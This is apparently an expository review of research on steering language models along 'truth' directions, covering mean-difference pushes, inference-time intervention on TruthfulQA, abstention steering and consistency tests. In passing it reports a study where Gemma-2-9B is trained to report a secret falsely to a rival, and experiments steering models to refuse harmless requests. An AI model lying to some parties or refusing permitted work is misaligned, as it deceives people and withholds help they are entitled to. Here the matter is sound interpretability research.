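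The formula for the direction mattered less in the larger model. Pushing from true to false worked almost completely with every direction trained on factual statements, with NIEs between 0.89 and 1.03. Pushing from false to true was harder, with NIEs between 0.54 and 0.81, possibly because most changes to a correct translation make it wrong, while few changes to a wrong one make it right. A push that only blurred the statement's content might therefore lower the verdict on true statements without raising it on false ones, which makes the push from false to true more informative.

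The strong effects in the 70-billion-parameter model are also hard to reconcile with the patching result, in which the full stop did not carry the relevant information for Spanish statements. The push may have worked mainly through the statement's last token. It may also have created a signal at the full stop that later layers can use but that is not normally there. In that case the experiment would show what the model can respond to, but not how it usually reaches its verdict.

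### The direction that separates likely from unlikely text

The most awkward result comes from text that is neither true nor false. Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-13B, an earlier model, write passages of up to 100 tokens, such as the start of a market report on knitted sweaters and a programmer's question about a software package. They ended half the passages with the model's most likely next token and half with its 100th most likely. The mean difference between the two groups should therefore encode how expected the text is.

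Probes trained on these passages are generally poor at detecting truth, and they do worse than chance on some sets of statements where the true ones tend to be less probable. Pushing along the mean difference still gave NIEs of 0.70 and 0.54 on the 13-billion-parameter model. Their sum, 1.24, is higher than garbling the prompt alone would produce, so the push partly reversed the verdicts. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the NIEs were 0.68 and 0.27, which sum to 0.95, so the pushes left true and false statements with nearly the same score.

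Marks and Tegmark suggest that the choice of test statements may explain this. Among the Spanish translations, truth correlates at 0.95 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigns to the text, since a correct translation is a far more predictable ending than a random word. Making a statement look more probable could therefore make it look more like a true translation. But the correlation does not show how steering along the likely-text direction changes the model's verdict. The model may base its verdict partly on probability, or the direction may happen to overlap with a separate truth direction. Marks and Tegmark leave open why these directions steer so well when the probes classify truth so badly.

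Negated translations could help show whether steering acts on truth or on the probability of the text, just as negated city statements can separate truth from association. For statements such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'", the correlation between truth and probability is −0.89, so a push that works by making text look probable should move the verdict the wrong way. Marks and Tegmark tested their probes on negated statements, and the results are good evidence that the models represent more than the probability of the text. But they report steering results only for the affirmative Spanish statements, where truth and probability are almost impossible to tell apart.

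The truth direction still did better than the likely-text direction, especially at flipping verdicts from true to false, where it scored 0.97 against 0.54 on the smaller model and 0.95 against 0.27 on the larger, so the probability of the text doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. The comparison isn't exact, because each direction's length depends on its own training text, so the pushes may have differed in size. The likely-text direction is still an obvious control for later versions of the test.

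### Repeating the experiment on the same and other models

The rerun by Bayat Makou and colleagues gave NIEs of 0.88 and 0.98 for the mean difference from cities and negations, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 in the original. The steering result reproduced more closely than some of the probe accuracies, which differed from the original by up to 10.5 percentage points. The rerun used the same model and statements and covered only one direction, so it supports the original numbers but doesn't show that they hold more widely.

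Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, flipped verdicts in two other model families, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2. They asked for a "Yes" or "No" on the accuracy of simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals. Instead of averaging activations, they searched for a direction by optimisation, adjusting a vector until it met three requirements:

- Adding it to false statements should produce "Yes".
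- Removing it from true statements should produce "No".
- It should change the model's responses to unrelated instructions as little as possible.

To remove a unit-length direction r from an activation h, they subtracted the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (r·h) r

They did this at every layer and token, and measured the percentage of correct answers that became incorrect. With a single direction, it was between 98.6% and 100% in all five models, which had 2 to 14 billion parameters.

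This is weaker evidence about truth than it appears from the percentages. A direction that encoded only the word "Yes" would meet the first two requirements, because adding it would produce "Yes" and removing it would produce "No". The optimisation selects for those answers, whereas a mean difference computed from bare statements doesn't involve answers. Yu and colleagues also found sets of up to five mutually perpendicular directions whose mixtures flipped the answers. The rate stayed at 100% in Qwen2.5-7B, but fell to 27.1% with five directions in the smallest Gemma model. They conclude that truth occupies several dimensions, but the search may instead have found several separate ways to change a one-word answer.

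Adarsh and colleagues tested four newer models on harder material, including fact-checked political and scientific claims, claims about film plots and questions about corporate lobbying. They computed mean-difference directions on 80% of each dataset and scaled them to length 1. On the remaining 20%, they counted how often steering switched the model's output from true to false or the reverse, both for statements alone and for statements with relevant context, such as a fact-checker's evidence. The table gives the range of results across eight datasets.

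| Model | Switched, statement alone | Switched, with context | Steering strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71–100% | 100% | 10–15 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 98–100% | 100% | 25–40 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% | 5–15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45–100% | 11–100% | 40–50 |

Llama's 71% was an exception, since steering switched all of its labels on the other seven datasets. Steering was much less effective on Qwen. With context, it switched fewer than half of Qwen's labels on five of the eight datasets, and only 11% where the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training. This difference may be partly because the steering was not strong enough. The best strength for Qwen in 14 of 16 cases was 50, the highest value reported for any model, so stronger steering might have switched more labels. Qwen models do not seem hard to steer in general, since Yu and colleagues achieved near-perfect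 rates on an earlier generation with optimised directions.

These percentages are also upper limits. For each model and dataset, Adarsh and colleagues report the combination of layer and strength that switched the most labels, and a typical combination would presumably switch fewer.

The prompts make a switch harder to interpret. In the experiment by Marks and Tegmark, the model decides whether the statement is true. Adarsh and colleagues tell the model which answer to give. One prompt asks it to support the statement and another asks it to refute it, and they keep only statements on which the model follows the instruction. An output is true if the dictated answer is correct. A switch therefore shows that steering made the model depart from its instructions. The push may have changed the model's view of the statement, or it may have made the model favour correct answers over dictated ones,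 which is closer to an answer push. They compute the direction at the last token of the prompt, just before the model responds, which fits the second reading at least as well as the first.

### What a flipped TRUE or FALSE leaves open

A single verdict word can change because the model now treats the statement differently, or because the push favours that word. The NIE partly guards against the second possibility, since a push that raises the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE by the same amount leaves their difference unchanged. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar check by subtracting a push's effect on a random token from its effect on the correct-answer token. But a direction that merely raised the probability of TRUE when added and FALSE when subtracted would still get a high NIE both ways. This is a serious worry for directions that researchers optimise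 to change the answer. It is less of a worry for Marks and Tegmark, because their directions come from text without labels and their pushes stop before the model is asked for its verdict.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* shows how easily a probe's training data can hide this kind of confusion. In its main experiment, the prompt gives Gemma-2-9B a secret value of 0 or 1, which the model has learned through rewards to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With the ally, the true value is always the answer the task calls for. A probe trained only on conversations with the ally ranked the true values almost exactly backwards in conversations with the rival (AUROC 0.006). This problem could not be detected from the probe's accuracy with the ally. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000.

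The same study addresses this problem by drawing two letters at random for each prompt and telling the model which letter stands for which value. A steering experiment could likewise ask for K if the statement is true and L if it is false, and swap the letters in half of the prompts. If a push changes how the model treats the statement, the model should become more likely to choose whichever letter stands for true, whereas a push that merely favours one answer word should have no consistent effect on the verdict.

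Changing the answer format would not separate truth from properties that correlate with it. Marks and Tegmark use only simple, uncontroversial facts, and they acknowledge that they cannot use these to distinguish true statements from widely believed or easily verified ones. If a direction encoded what most people believe, pushing along it would flip the model's verdicts on these translations just as a truth direction would.

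A new label also doesn't show how far the change extends. A model pushed to label "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" TRUE might then translate "silla" as "neighbor", or it might still translate it correctly as "chair". Marks and Tegmark recorded only the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE, which are compatible with either outcome. Schouten and colleagues move the model's representation of one sentence and check whether its assessment of a related sentence changes correctly. They contrast this with tests that look for the largest change in the predicted token.

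## Steering the answers to open questions

An answer push changes text that the model writes itself, so it can do more than switch the answer between TRUE and FALSE. If someone asks which country Chicago is in, the model can name the right country, name a wrong one or answer "I don't know". Its answers can therefore become more truthful because it recalls a fact it would otherwise have got wrong, stops repeating a popular misconception, or declines to answer more often. All three changes may raise a benchmark score, but they support different conclusions about what the direction does.

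### Inference-time intervention step by step

The best-known method for steering a model's answers is inference-time intervention (ITI), which Li and colleagues introduced in June 2023. It changes the outputs of individual attention heads, each of which adds its own vector to the residual stream. The method has five steps.

1. Pair every TruthfulQA question with each of its reference answers, some true and some false, which gives 5,918 pairs. Run the model on each pair and save every head's output at the last token.
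2. Train one linear probe per head on four fifths of the pairs, and measure its accuracy on the rest.
3. Keep the K heads with the most accurate probes.
4. For each of these heads, compute the mean-difference direction θ, scaled to length 1, and the standard deviation σ of the head's outputs along θ.
5. Each time the model generates a token, shift the output z of every selected head:

z′ = z + ασθ

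The factor σ makes the shift in each head's output proportional to the standard deviation of that head's outputs along θ. With α = 15, steering shifts the output of a head with a standard deviation of 0.1 by 1.5, and that of a head with a standard deviation of 0.4 by 6.

In LLaMA-7B, the probes on many heads did no better than chance, while the best one was right 83.3% of the time. A single probe on the outputs of all heads together reached only 84.4%. The 40-point gap between probe accuracy and the accuracy of the model's answers comes from results like these, but it compares different tasks. A probe classifies a finished answer as true or false, so guessing would be right about half the time, while the model has to produce its own answer.

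Li and colleagues tried different values of K and α on 81 questions and settled on 48 heads and α = 15, which is a very large push. Even in the best head, where the probe is right 83% of the time, the average scores of true and false answers are a little less than two standard deviations apart, assuming the scores follow bell curves. A shift of 15 standard deviations is more than seven times that distance. As with the repeated additions in Marks and Tegmark's experiment, success at this strength doesn't show that a push of normal size would be enough.

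### How TruthfulQA scores a free answer

Human marking is expensive, so Li and colleagues used two fine-tuned GPT-3 models as judges, one to classify whether an answer is true and the other whether it is informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative, and it is the reference answer for some questions. People also marked a set of LLaMA-7B's answers without knowing which came from the steered model. Compared with these human marks, the automatic judges labelled slightly too many answers true and slightly too few informative, but they did not seem biased towards either version of the model.

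A model could get a perfect score for truth by never answering. The main score therefore multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. A model that declines every question scores zero, but declining some questions can still raise the score. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 30 correctly and 70 wrongly, and all the answers are informative. Its score is 30%. If it replaces 40 of the wrong answers with "I have no comment", 70% of its answers are true and 60% are informative, so the score rises to 42% with no new correct answers. If it replaces all 70, the score falls back to 30%.

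Li and colleagues found the same rise and fall as they increased the steering strength, and the model answered "I have no comment" more often at higher strengths. The curve's shape is therefore not evidence that steering helps the model recall facts.

The truth score alone can be misleading. In one variant, Li and colleagues selected individual entries of the heads' outputs instead of whole heads. LLaMA-7B then gave true answers to 55.3% of the questions, compared with 45.1% under the standard method. But its combined score was lower (39.2% compared with 42.3%) because only about 71% of its answers were informative.

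### What the gain consists of

The most quoted result is that ITI raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. The paper's abstract calls this an improvement in truthfulness, but the figures are for the combined score. The table also gives the share of true answers, the share of informative answers (calculated by dividing the combined score by the share of true answers) and the accuracy on a multiple-choice version of the test.

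| Model | True answers | Combined score | Informative answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 → 45.1% | 30.5 → 42.3% | 97 → 94% | 25.7 → 28.8% |
| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6% | 32.5 → 65.1% | 99 → 98% | 27.8 → 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6% | 51.5 → 74.0% | 93 → 84% | 33.3 → 38.9% |

Uninformative answers explain very little of Alpaca's gain. Their share rose by less than two percentage points, while the share of true answers rose by 34. For Vicuna, another instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, uninformative answers could account for about nine points of the 33-point gain.

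The multiple-choice results cast doubt on whether the rest of the gain comes from better recall. In this version, the model writes nothing and scores a point if it assigns a truthful reference answer a higher probability than any false one. Steering doubled the share of true answers that Alpaca wrote, but raised its multiple-choice accuracy by only four percentage points. If steering had made the correct facts much easier to retrieve, truthful answers should have ranked first more often. The test is strict, since a truthful answer can become much more probable and still rank behind one popular falsehood. But the pattern also fits a model that has become more sceptical in what it writes, which is a good strategy on questions designed to invite misconceptions.

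The direction matters. Even at its best strength, steering along a random direction raised LLaMA-7B's share of true answers only from 31.6% to 32.3%. But it also disturbed the model's predictions on ordinary text far less than steering along the mean difference did, so the two directions were not compared at equally disruptive strengths.

Li and colleagues then applied the TruthfulQA directions, unchanged, to other sets of questions. For Natural Questions (real Google queries) and TriviaQA (trivia questions), they had GPT-4 write a plausible false answer to each question and checked whether the model assigned the correct answer a higher probability. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it rose from 35.7% to 40.2%, which Li and colleagues attribute to the exam's similarity to TruthfulQA.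 The directions therefore capture more than the quirks of one benchmark. But the gains are small on questions that mainly test recall, and none of these tests required the model to produce the fact itself.

When each method could use only 5% of the TruthfulQA questions, putting examples of truthful answers in the prompt raised LLaMA-7B's combined score from 30.5% to 49.5%, while ITI raised it to 43.5%. Using both raised it to 51.4%, but multiple-choice accuracy was the same as with the prompt alone. Prompting can evidently produce much of ITI's improvement without changing the activations.

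These results are for models from 2023. *The Confidence Manifold* more recently found a smaller effect in Qwen2-7B, where steering shifted the rate of hallucinations (confident false answers) by 9.1 percentage points, although the scores are not directly comparable.

### The best strength differs by question

ITI uses the same steering strength, α, for every question. *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression* (Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested ITI on Llama2-Chat-7B at five strengths from 5 to 25. On Natural Questions, the model answered different questions correctly at different strengths. It answered "What flag is red and has a gold star?" wrongly at all five.

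They therefore built a system called LITO that chooses among the five answers. A small recurrent network reads the model's last-layer activations for the whole series and predicts which answers are correct. LITO returns the one in which the model was most confident, or "I have no comment" if the network rejects all five. Their score for balancing truth against usefulness is

TA = √(truthfulness × accuracy)

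where truthfulness is the share of answers that are either correct or "I have no comment", and accuracy is the share that are correct. This score rewards non-answers too. In the example of 30 correct and 70 wrong answers, replacing 40 wrong ones with "I have no comment" raises it from 30% to 46%.

| Question set | No steering | ITI at its best single strength | LITO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.2 | 31.7 | 38.8 |
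| SciQ | 65.4 | 66.1 | 66.2 |
| TriviaQA | 70.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.1 | 49.9 | 49.6 |

The scores are for Llama2-Chat-7B. Steering at a single strength helped little outside TruthfulQA, even though the researchers picked the best of the five strengths after seeing the results. LITO did clearly better on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but Fatahi Bayat and colleagues note that it sacrifices some accuracy for truthfulness. Its advantage over ITI therefore comes largely from declining to answer at the right times.

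The variation between strengths is harder to interpret. Some questions may need stronger steering before the model states a fact it knows. But trying five strengths also gives the model five attempts, and any disturbance that changes an uncertain answer will sometimes change it to the right one. Steering along a random direction at the same five strengths would show how many correct answers appear by chance.

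### Steering towards "unknown"

Sadeghi and Becker included such a control in an experiment on 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions. They allowed the models to say "I don't know". Each model answered every question six times, once by always choosing the most probable token and five times by random sampling. The repeated answers let them sort the model's errors into groups:

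- A reachable error is a wrong main answer where at least one of the five samples was correct.
- An uncertain error has no correct answer among the six, and at most two samples repeat the wrong main answer.
- A confident error also has no correct answer, but at least four samples repeat the wrong one.

They then computed a direction for "unknown" by subtracting the mean activation on questions with at least one correct answer among the six from the mean activation on questions with none. They steered along this direction from the last token of the prompt onwards, and compared the effect with that of a random direction that disturbed neutral text equally. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

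| Change after steering | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors: more abstentions | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Same, random direction | +7 | +9 | +1 |
| Confident errors: more abstentions | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct answers: more abstentions | +7 | +3 | +1 |
| Reachable errors: now correct | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Same, random direction | 6 | 6 | 9 |

Steering towards "unknown" turned many uncertain errors into abstentions and lost few correct answers. It hardly changed the confident errors, which a user would most want a warning about because asking again would usually produce the same wrong answer.

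The push corrected only about ten answers in all, out of 71, 33 and 35 reachable errors in the three models. The random push corrected nine. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that the pushes tipped answers that were nearly tied rather than retrieving facts. However, a push towards "unknown" is an odd way to look for better recall, since it is mainly meant to make the model decline to answer. With so few errors, the test could also have missed a modest effect.

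Uncertain answers seem to change easily under any disturbance. When Sadeghi and Becker pushed harder along the random direction, the model also abstained far more on uncertain errors than on confident ones. This difference is therefore weak evidence that the "unknown" direction itself encodes uncertainty. The "unknown" direction differs from the random one in producing more abstentions for the same amount of disturbance.

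The direction may not encode missing knowledge either. The models declined most PopQA questions before any steering, and these abstentions made up 68 to 92% of the questions they did not answer correctly. The mean difference therefore mostly separates questions the model would decline from questions it would answer correctly. Sadeghi and Becker did not test a direction computed from wrong answers alone, which would have helped to distinguish not knowing an answer from being about to decline.

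They also tried steering only when a probe flagged the question as unknown, which is a simple way to adjust the steering strength to each question. In Llama, this reduced the extra abstentions on correctly answered questions from seven points to two, but kept only 65% of the gain on uncertain errors. They had decided in advance that the method should keep at least 80% of the gain with no more than half of the extra abstentions, and only Qwen met this standard. When they replaced the probe with the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer, only Llama met it.

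### Declining as a way of starting a sentence

Pushing a model towards abstention can change the form of its answer without affecting the knowledge behind it. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied this in models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. In Qwen3-1.7B, pushing along each of three quite different directions, between 50 and 81 degrees apart, made the model start most of its previously wrong answers like a refusal, usually with "As". But only about a third of these answers became actual refusals, and in the rest the model went on to give an answer.

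Kazei then forced the model to start its answers with the same words, without changing any activations. About a third of the answers again became refusals. Steering in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers but left the correct answers intact. The direction seems to control how the model starts its reply, with the rest following from the opening words. Larger models may work differently, and a complete "I don't know" is better than an unfinished refusal. Still, an increase in abstentions could come from a direction that controls a common opening phrase, and forcing the phrase is an easy way to check.

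Two experiments on larger models also suggest that declining to answer is controlled separately. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that in Gemma 4 31B, the direction separating answers from abstentions is almost exactly at right angles to the one separating correct answers from incorrect ones (cosine −0.01). *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B on 500 new questions. The abstention rate fell from 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

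The fall in abstentions is much larger than any effect ITI had on recall, but the vector came from comparing two groups of questions, those where the model strongly preferred its best answer over abstaining and those where it did not. The result is good evidence that the model uses this preference when it decides whether to answer. It does not show whether the additional answers were correct.

### More confidence in the same answer

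A test of recall needs questions where declining cannot raise the score. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* comes close with its 1,024 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions with verified answers. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, writes nothing in this test. For each question q, the researchers took the correct answer a⁺ and a distractor a⁻, which is the answer to another question of the same type, so that they compared one person's name with another's. The measure is

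diff(q) = log P(a⁺ | q) − log P(a⁻ | q)

and the effect of a push is the change in this difference. They compared two kinds of truth direction. A domain-general direction separates true from false across many subjects and kinds of lying. A domain-specific direction separates them in only one area, and the researchers computed it after removing the general directions from the activations.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that steering along domain-specific directions raised the odds of the correct answer over the distractor by about 5% on average (0.05 in log-odds), while steering along the domain-general direction lowered them by about 7% (0.07 in log-odds). The paper suggests that the general direction lowered the odds because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Steering along a direction specific to sycophancy lowered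 them even more.

The gain was minimal on the roughly one in ten questions where the model had preferred the distractor, and largest, at about 0.10, where the model was already most confident of the correct answer. The domain-specific directions that worked mainly made the distractor less likely and barely changed the probability of the correct answer. That probability should have risen if steering had helped the model recall the fact.

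This test left few mistakes for steering to correct. A randomly chosen name of the right type is an easy distractor, and the model preferred the correct answer about nine times out of ten without steering. Harder distractors, such as the model's own wrong answers, would better test whether steering can bring out a fact that the model has learned but fails to give.

The paper also has few controls. It reports results for only one strength, α = −2, compared with the unsteered model. The sign is presumably negative because the probes treat lies as the positive class, so subtracting the direction pushes the model towards truth. The paper describes no test with α = +2, which should reverse the effects if they depend on truth, and no test with a random direction of the same length. Both controls are important for effects as small as 0.05.

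### Choosing heads by their causal effect

The weak results could be partly due to steering the wrong heads, since the heads where a probe is most accurate may have little influence on the answer. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) instead selects heads by their effect on the response. The method starts with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as requests to answer "What is time?" in prose and in verse, and collects the model's response to each.

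They then use activation patching, copying one head's output from the verse run into a run on the prose prompt p. The head's indirect effect is

IE = log P(r′ | p, head replaced) − log P(r | p, head replaced)

where r is the original prose response and r′ is the verse response. A high value means that this head alone makes the model favour verse despite the request for prose. After scoring every head in this way, they steer the ones with the highest values. The measure uses the probability of the whole response, so it doesn't depend on a single word such as TRUE.

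The experiments covered three models and tested whether steering could make them refuse harmless requests, be less sycophantic, and write in verse. Another language model judged the responses, counting one as a success only if it showed the intended behaviour, stayed on topic and read fluently. Across all tasks and steering methods, the average success rate was 40% for attention heads selected by causal effect, 34% for heads selected by probe accuracy and 27% for random heads.

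The difference is larger for the kind of steering that ITI uses. When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues added the mean difference to the selected heads, the averages across the nine combinations of model and task were 51% for heads selected by causal effect, 37% for heads selected by probe accuracy and 32% for random heads. Selecting by causal effect beat selecting by probe accuracy in eight of the nine combinations. Steering the heads with high probe accuracy therefore worked only slightly better than steering random heads.

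These averages cover a wide range of steering strengths and numbers of heads, including many poor settings, so they measure how reliably each method works rather than its best performance. In some cases, steering all the heads worked as well as steering only the selected ones.

None of the three tasks is about factual truth, and prompt pairs would be harder to construct for a task that was. The researcher would need two nearly identical prompts that lead the same model to a true and a false answer to the same question. One prompt could tell the model to lie, but the heads with the highest scores might then be the ones that carry that instruction. In that case, steering them would reveal little about why the model repeats a misconception when it hasn't been told to lie.

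## Whether answers to related questions change to match

If steering makes a model treat "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true, its other answers about Chicago should change to match. The model should accept that people there pay in Canadian dollars and reject the claim that the city is in Illinois. Steering that only favours the word TRUE should instead make the model more likely to answer TRUE to both claims. Asking several related questions can therefore help distinguish the two effects when a single answer cannot.

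### A family of questions about Chicago

For the Chicago statement, a small family of test items could be:

- a paraphrase: "Chicago is a Canadian city."
- a consequence: "The official currency in Chicago is the Canadian dollar."
- the negation: "The city of Chicago is not in Canada."
- a contradiction: "Chicago is in the state of Illinois."
- an unrelated fact: "The city of Paris is in France."

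The paraphrase and the consequence are supported items because they would be true if Chicago were in Canada, and the negation and the contradiction are opposed items because they would be false.

The currency question is harder than the paraphrase. The paraphrase shares most of its words with the steered statement, so a model could get it right by matching words. To answer the currency question, the model has to combine the altered verdict with a fact that steering doesn't supply, that Canada uses the Canadian dollar. The researcher should check beforehand that the model can state this fact, because otherwise there is no reason to expect its answer to change.

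Steering does not change the model's weights, so each related question has to follow the steered statement in the same prompt, where attention can carry the altered information forward. The prompt should not include the model's verdict on the steered statement, because the word TRUE in the text may be enough to produce matching answers. Each question should also be asked in a separate run so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. The results should be compared with answers to the same prompt without steering, since a false statement in the prompt could itself change the answers that follow.

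### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how the probability of TRUE should change for each item under four explanations of a successful flip.

| Item | Without the push | Changed belief | Bias towards TRUE | Change confined to the target's answer token | General disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered statement | low | rises | rises | rises | rises towards the middle |
| Paraphrase | low | rises | rises | stays | rises towards the middle |
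| Consequence (currency) | low | rises | rises | stays | rises towards the middle |
| Negation | high | falls | rises | stays | falls towards the middle |
| Contradiction (Illinois) | high | falls | rises | stays | falls towards the middle |
| Unrelated fact (Paris) | high | stays | rises | stays | falls towards the middle |

The opposed items distinguish a changed belief from a bias towards TRUE. But if a model already gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.99, the bias can barely raise it. An unrelated falsehood, such as "Paris is in Poland", would show the bias much more clearly.

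Disruption is harder to rule out than the table may suggest. A push that makes the model less certain of everything raises the low probabilities and lowers the high ones, as a changed belief would on every item about Chicago. Only the unrelated items distinguish the two. Checking whether the verdicts cross the midpoint also helps, as it does with the NIE. Another check is to reverse the push by subtracting the truth direction from the false Chicago statement, which should not weaken the verdicts if the push changes belief but would weaken them if it disrupts the model.

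### Why the push must stay on one statement

Suppose the researcher adds the direction at every token, including those of the test items. In the simplest case, the model's log-odds of TRUE are a linear function of the activation h, with weights u and a constant b:

s(h) = u·h + b

The push adds the same amount, α(u·θ), to the log-odds for every sentence, as it does to a probe's score. If the log-odds of TRUE are −3 for "Chicago is in Canada" and +3 for "Chicago is not in Canada", a push that adds 4 raises them to +1 and +7, or probabilities of 0.73 and 0.999. The model then labels both the statement and its negation TRUE.

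*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes steering as a constant shift in the log-odds of a concept, whatever the input. Its experiments support this simple model, at least for a moderate range of strengths. Steering made models behave more like a chosen persona, and the share of matching behaviour followed the S-shaped curve expected from such a shift. These experiments did not concern truth, but a truth direction that works in the same way would push a statement and its negation in the same direction.

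When the researcher steers only at the tokens of "Chicago is in Canada", nothing is added at the tokens of the later test items. The answers to those items can change only if the model uses information from the steered tokens, and how it uses that information can depend on the item's wording. Steering can still make the model favor TRUE in general, so the opposed items remain necessary.

### Turning the pattern into a score

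Let Δᵢ be the change in the probability of TRUE for item i, and let sᵢ be +1 for a supported item and −1 for an opposed one. A simple coherence score averages the changes after correcting their signs:

C = (1/n) Σ sᵢΔᵢ

With invented numbers, suppose a push changes the paraphrase by +0.40, the currency statement by +0.25, the negation by −0.35 and the Illinois statement by −0.20. The score is

C = (0.40 + 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.30

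A push that raises all four by 0.30 gets (0.30 + 0.30 − 0.30 − 0.30) / 4 = 0.

The uniform rise scores zero only if there are equal numbers of supported and opposed items. With three supported items and one opposed, it would score 0.15. The score should also leave out the steered statement, because the push is meant to change the verdict on that statement.

A positive score can be misleading. Changes of +0.60 on both supported items and 0 on both opposed ones also average 0.30, but the model would be more likely to place Chicago in Canada and no less likely to place it in Illinois. Disrupting the model can also produce a score of 0.30, by moving the supported items from 0.10 to 0.40 and the opposed ones from 0.90 to 0.60. Researchers should therefore report each item separately, along with the change on unrelated statements.

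### Pushing a premise and reading the hypothesis

Schouten and colleagues came close to this design in a study from April 2024, revised in 2025. Each of their examples pairs one or more premises with a hypothesis that the premises either entail or contradict. One of their datasets, EntailmentBank, consists of school science questions. A prompt might contain the question of when New York has its shortest period of daylight, followed by two premises labeled as correct: New York is in the northern hemisphere, and December falls in its winter. These entail the answer "December" and contradict "June". The other dataset, SNLI, consists of descriptions of pictures that the model is not given. The premise "Four children are playing in some water" entails the hypothesis "The children are wet".

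Before pushing anything, they measured how the premises in the text affect a truth probe's reading of the hypothesis. Each hypothesis appears in two versions, one ending in "is correct" and the other in "is incorrect". If the probe gives them probabilities p(h⁺) and p(h⁻), the reading for the hypothesis is

p(h) = ½[1 − p(h⁻) + p(h⁺)]

Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, for example, give a reading of 0.75. The premise effect is the change when an affirmed premise q⁺ comes before the hypothesis:

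PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h)

It should be positive for entailed hypotheses and negative for contradicted ones, and Schouten and colleagues count effects in the wrong direction as errors. They also define four consistency errors, all in multiples of the premise effect:

- E1 = |p(h; q̃) − p(h)| / |PE|, where q̃ is a premise made of random letters. It should have no effect.
- E2 = |p(h; q′) − p(h)| / |PE|, where q′ is an unrelated premise. It should have little effect.
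- E3 = max{[p(h; q⁻) − p(h)] / PE, 0}, where q⁻ is a premise that the prompt calls incorrect. A model that takes the prompt at its word should not move the hypothesis the same way as it would for an affirmed premise.
- E4 = |p(h; q⁻) − p(h; q⁺)| / |PE|. A model that relies on its own assessment of the premise should ignore whether the prompt calls it correct.

E3 and E4 are based on opposite assumptions about behaviour, so they cannot both be zero. If a hypothesis has a reading of 0.5 on its own, 0.9 after an affirmed premise and 0.6 after a negated one, E3 is 0.25 and E4 is 0.75, which add up to 1, the lowest possible total.

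The table shows results for Llama-2-13B on EntailmentBank, with each probe at its most accurate layer. The first row uses the model's own probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect".

| Reading | Entailed, premises affirmed | Entailed, premises negated | Entailed, no premises | Contradicted, premises affirmed | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own output | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 1.38 | 1.18 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
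| Mean difference, trained without premises | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.48 | 1.20 | 0.49 | 1.39 |
| Mean difference, trained with premises | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 1.33 |
| Logistic regression, trained with premises | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

Relevant premises move the average reading the right way in every row, but irrelevant text also has large effects. An E1 of 1.48 means that a premise of random letters typically shifted the reading about one and a half times as far as the real premise did. Training the probe on prompts with premises roughly halved this error but did not remove it, so some of the response to a premise does not depend on its meaning.

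On SNLI, the probes depended much less on whether the prompt called the premise correct. For the mean-difference probe trained with premises, the average reading of an entailed hypothesis rose from 0.52 to 0.94 after an affirmed premise and to 0.86 after a negated one. Mentioning the premise therefore had almost the full effect even when the prompt rejected it. If a premise's truth value makes so little difference, steering it may not reveal much.

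The steering experiment used EntailmentBank and Llama-2-13B. Schouten and colleagues tested directions from the mean difference, logistic regression and contrast-consistent reflection, a variant of CCS that looks for a direction along which the affirmed and negated versions of a statement mirror each other. They shifted the model's activations in layers 8 to 14, at the word "correct" or "incorrect" after each premise and at the full stop that follows it, as Marks and Tegmark had done at the end of their statements. They scaled every shift to the length of the mean difference.

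Pushing affirmed premises towards false lowered the readings for entailed hypotheses and raised those for contradicted hypotheses, as expected from a change in the premises. The largest change was a fall of about ten percentage points for entailed hypotheses. Pushes along the logistic direction had smaller effects than equally long pushes along the other two directions. Changing "correct" to "incorrect" in the text lowered the reading by 15 to 28 points in the three probe rows of the table. The push had a smaller effect than this rewording, but not a trivial one.

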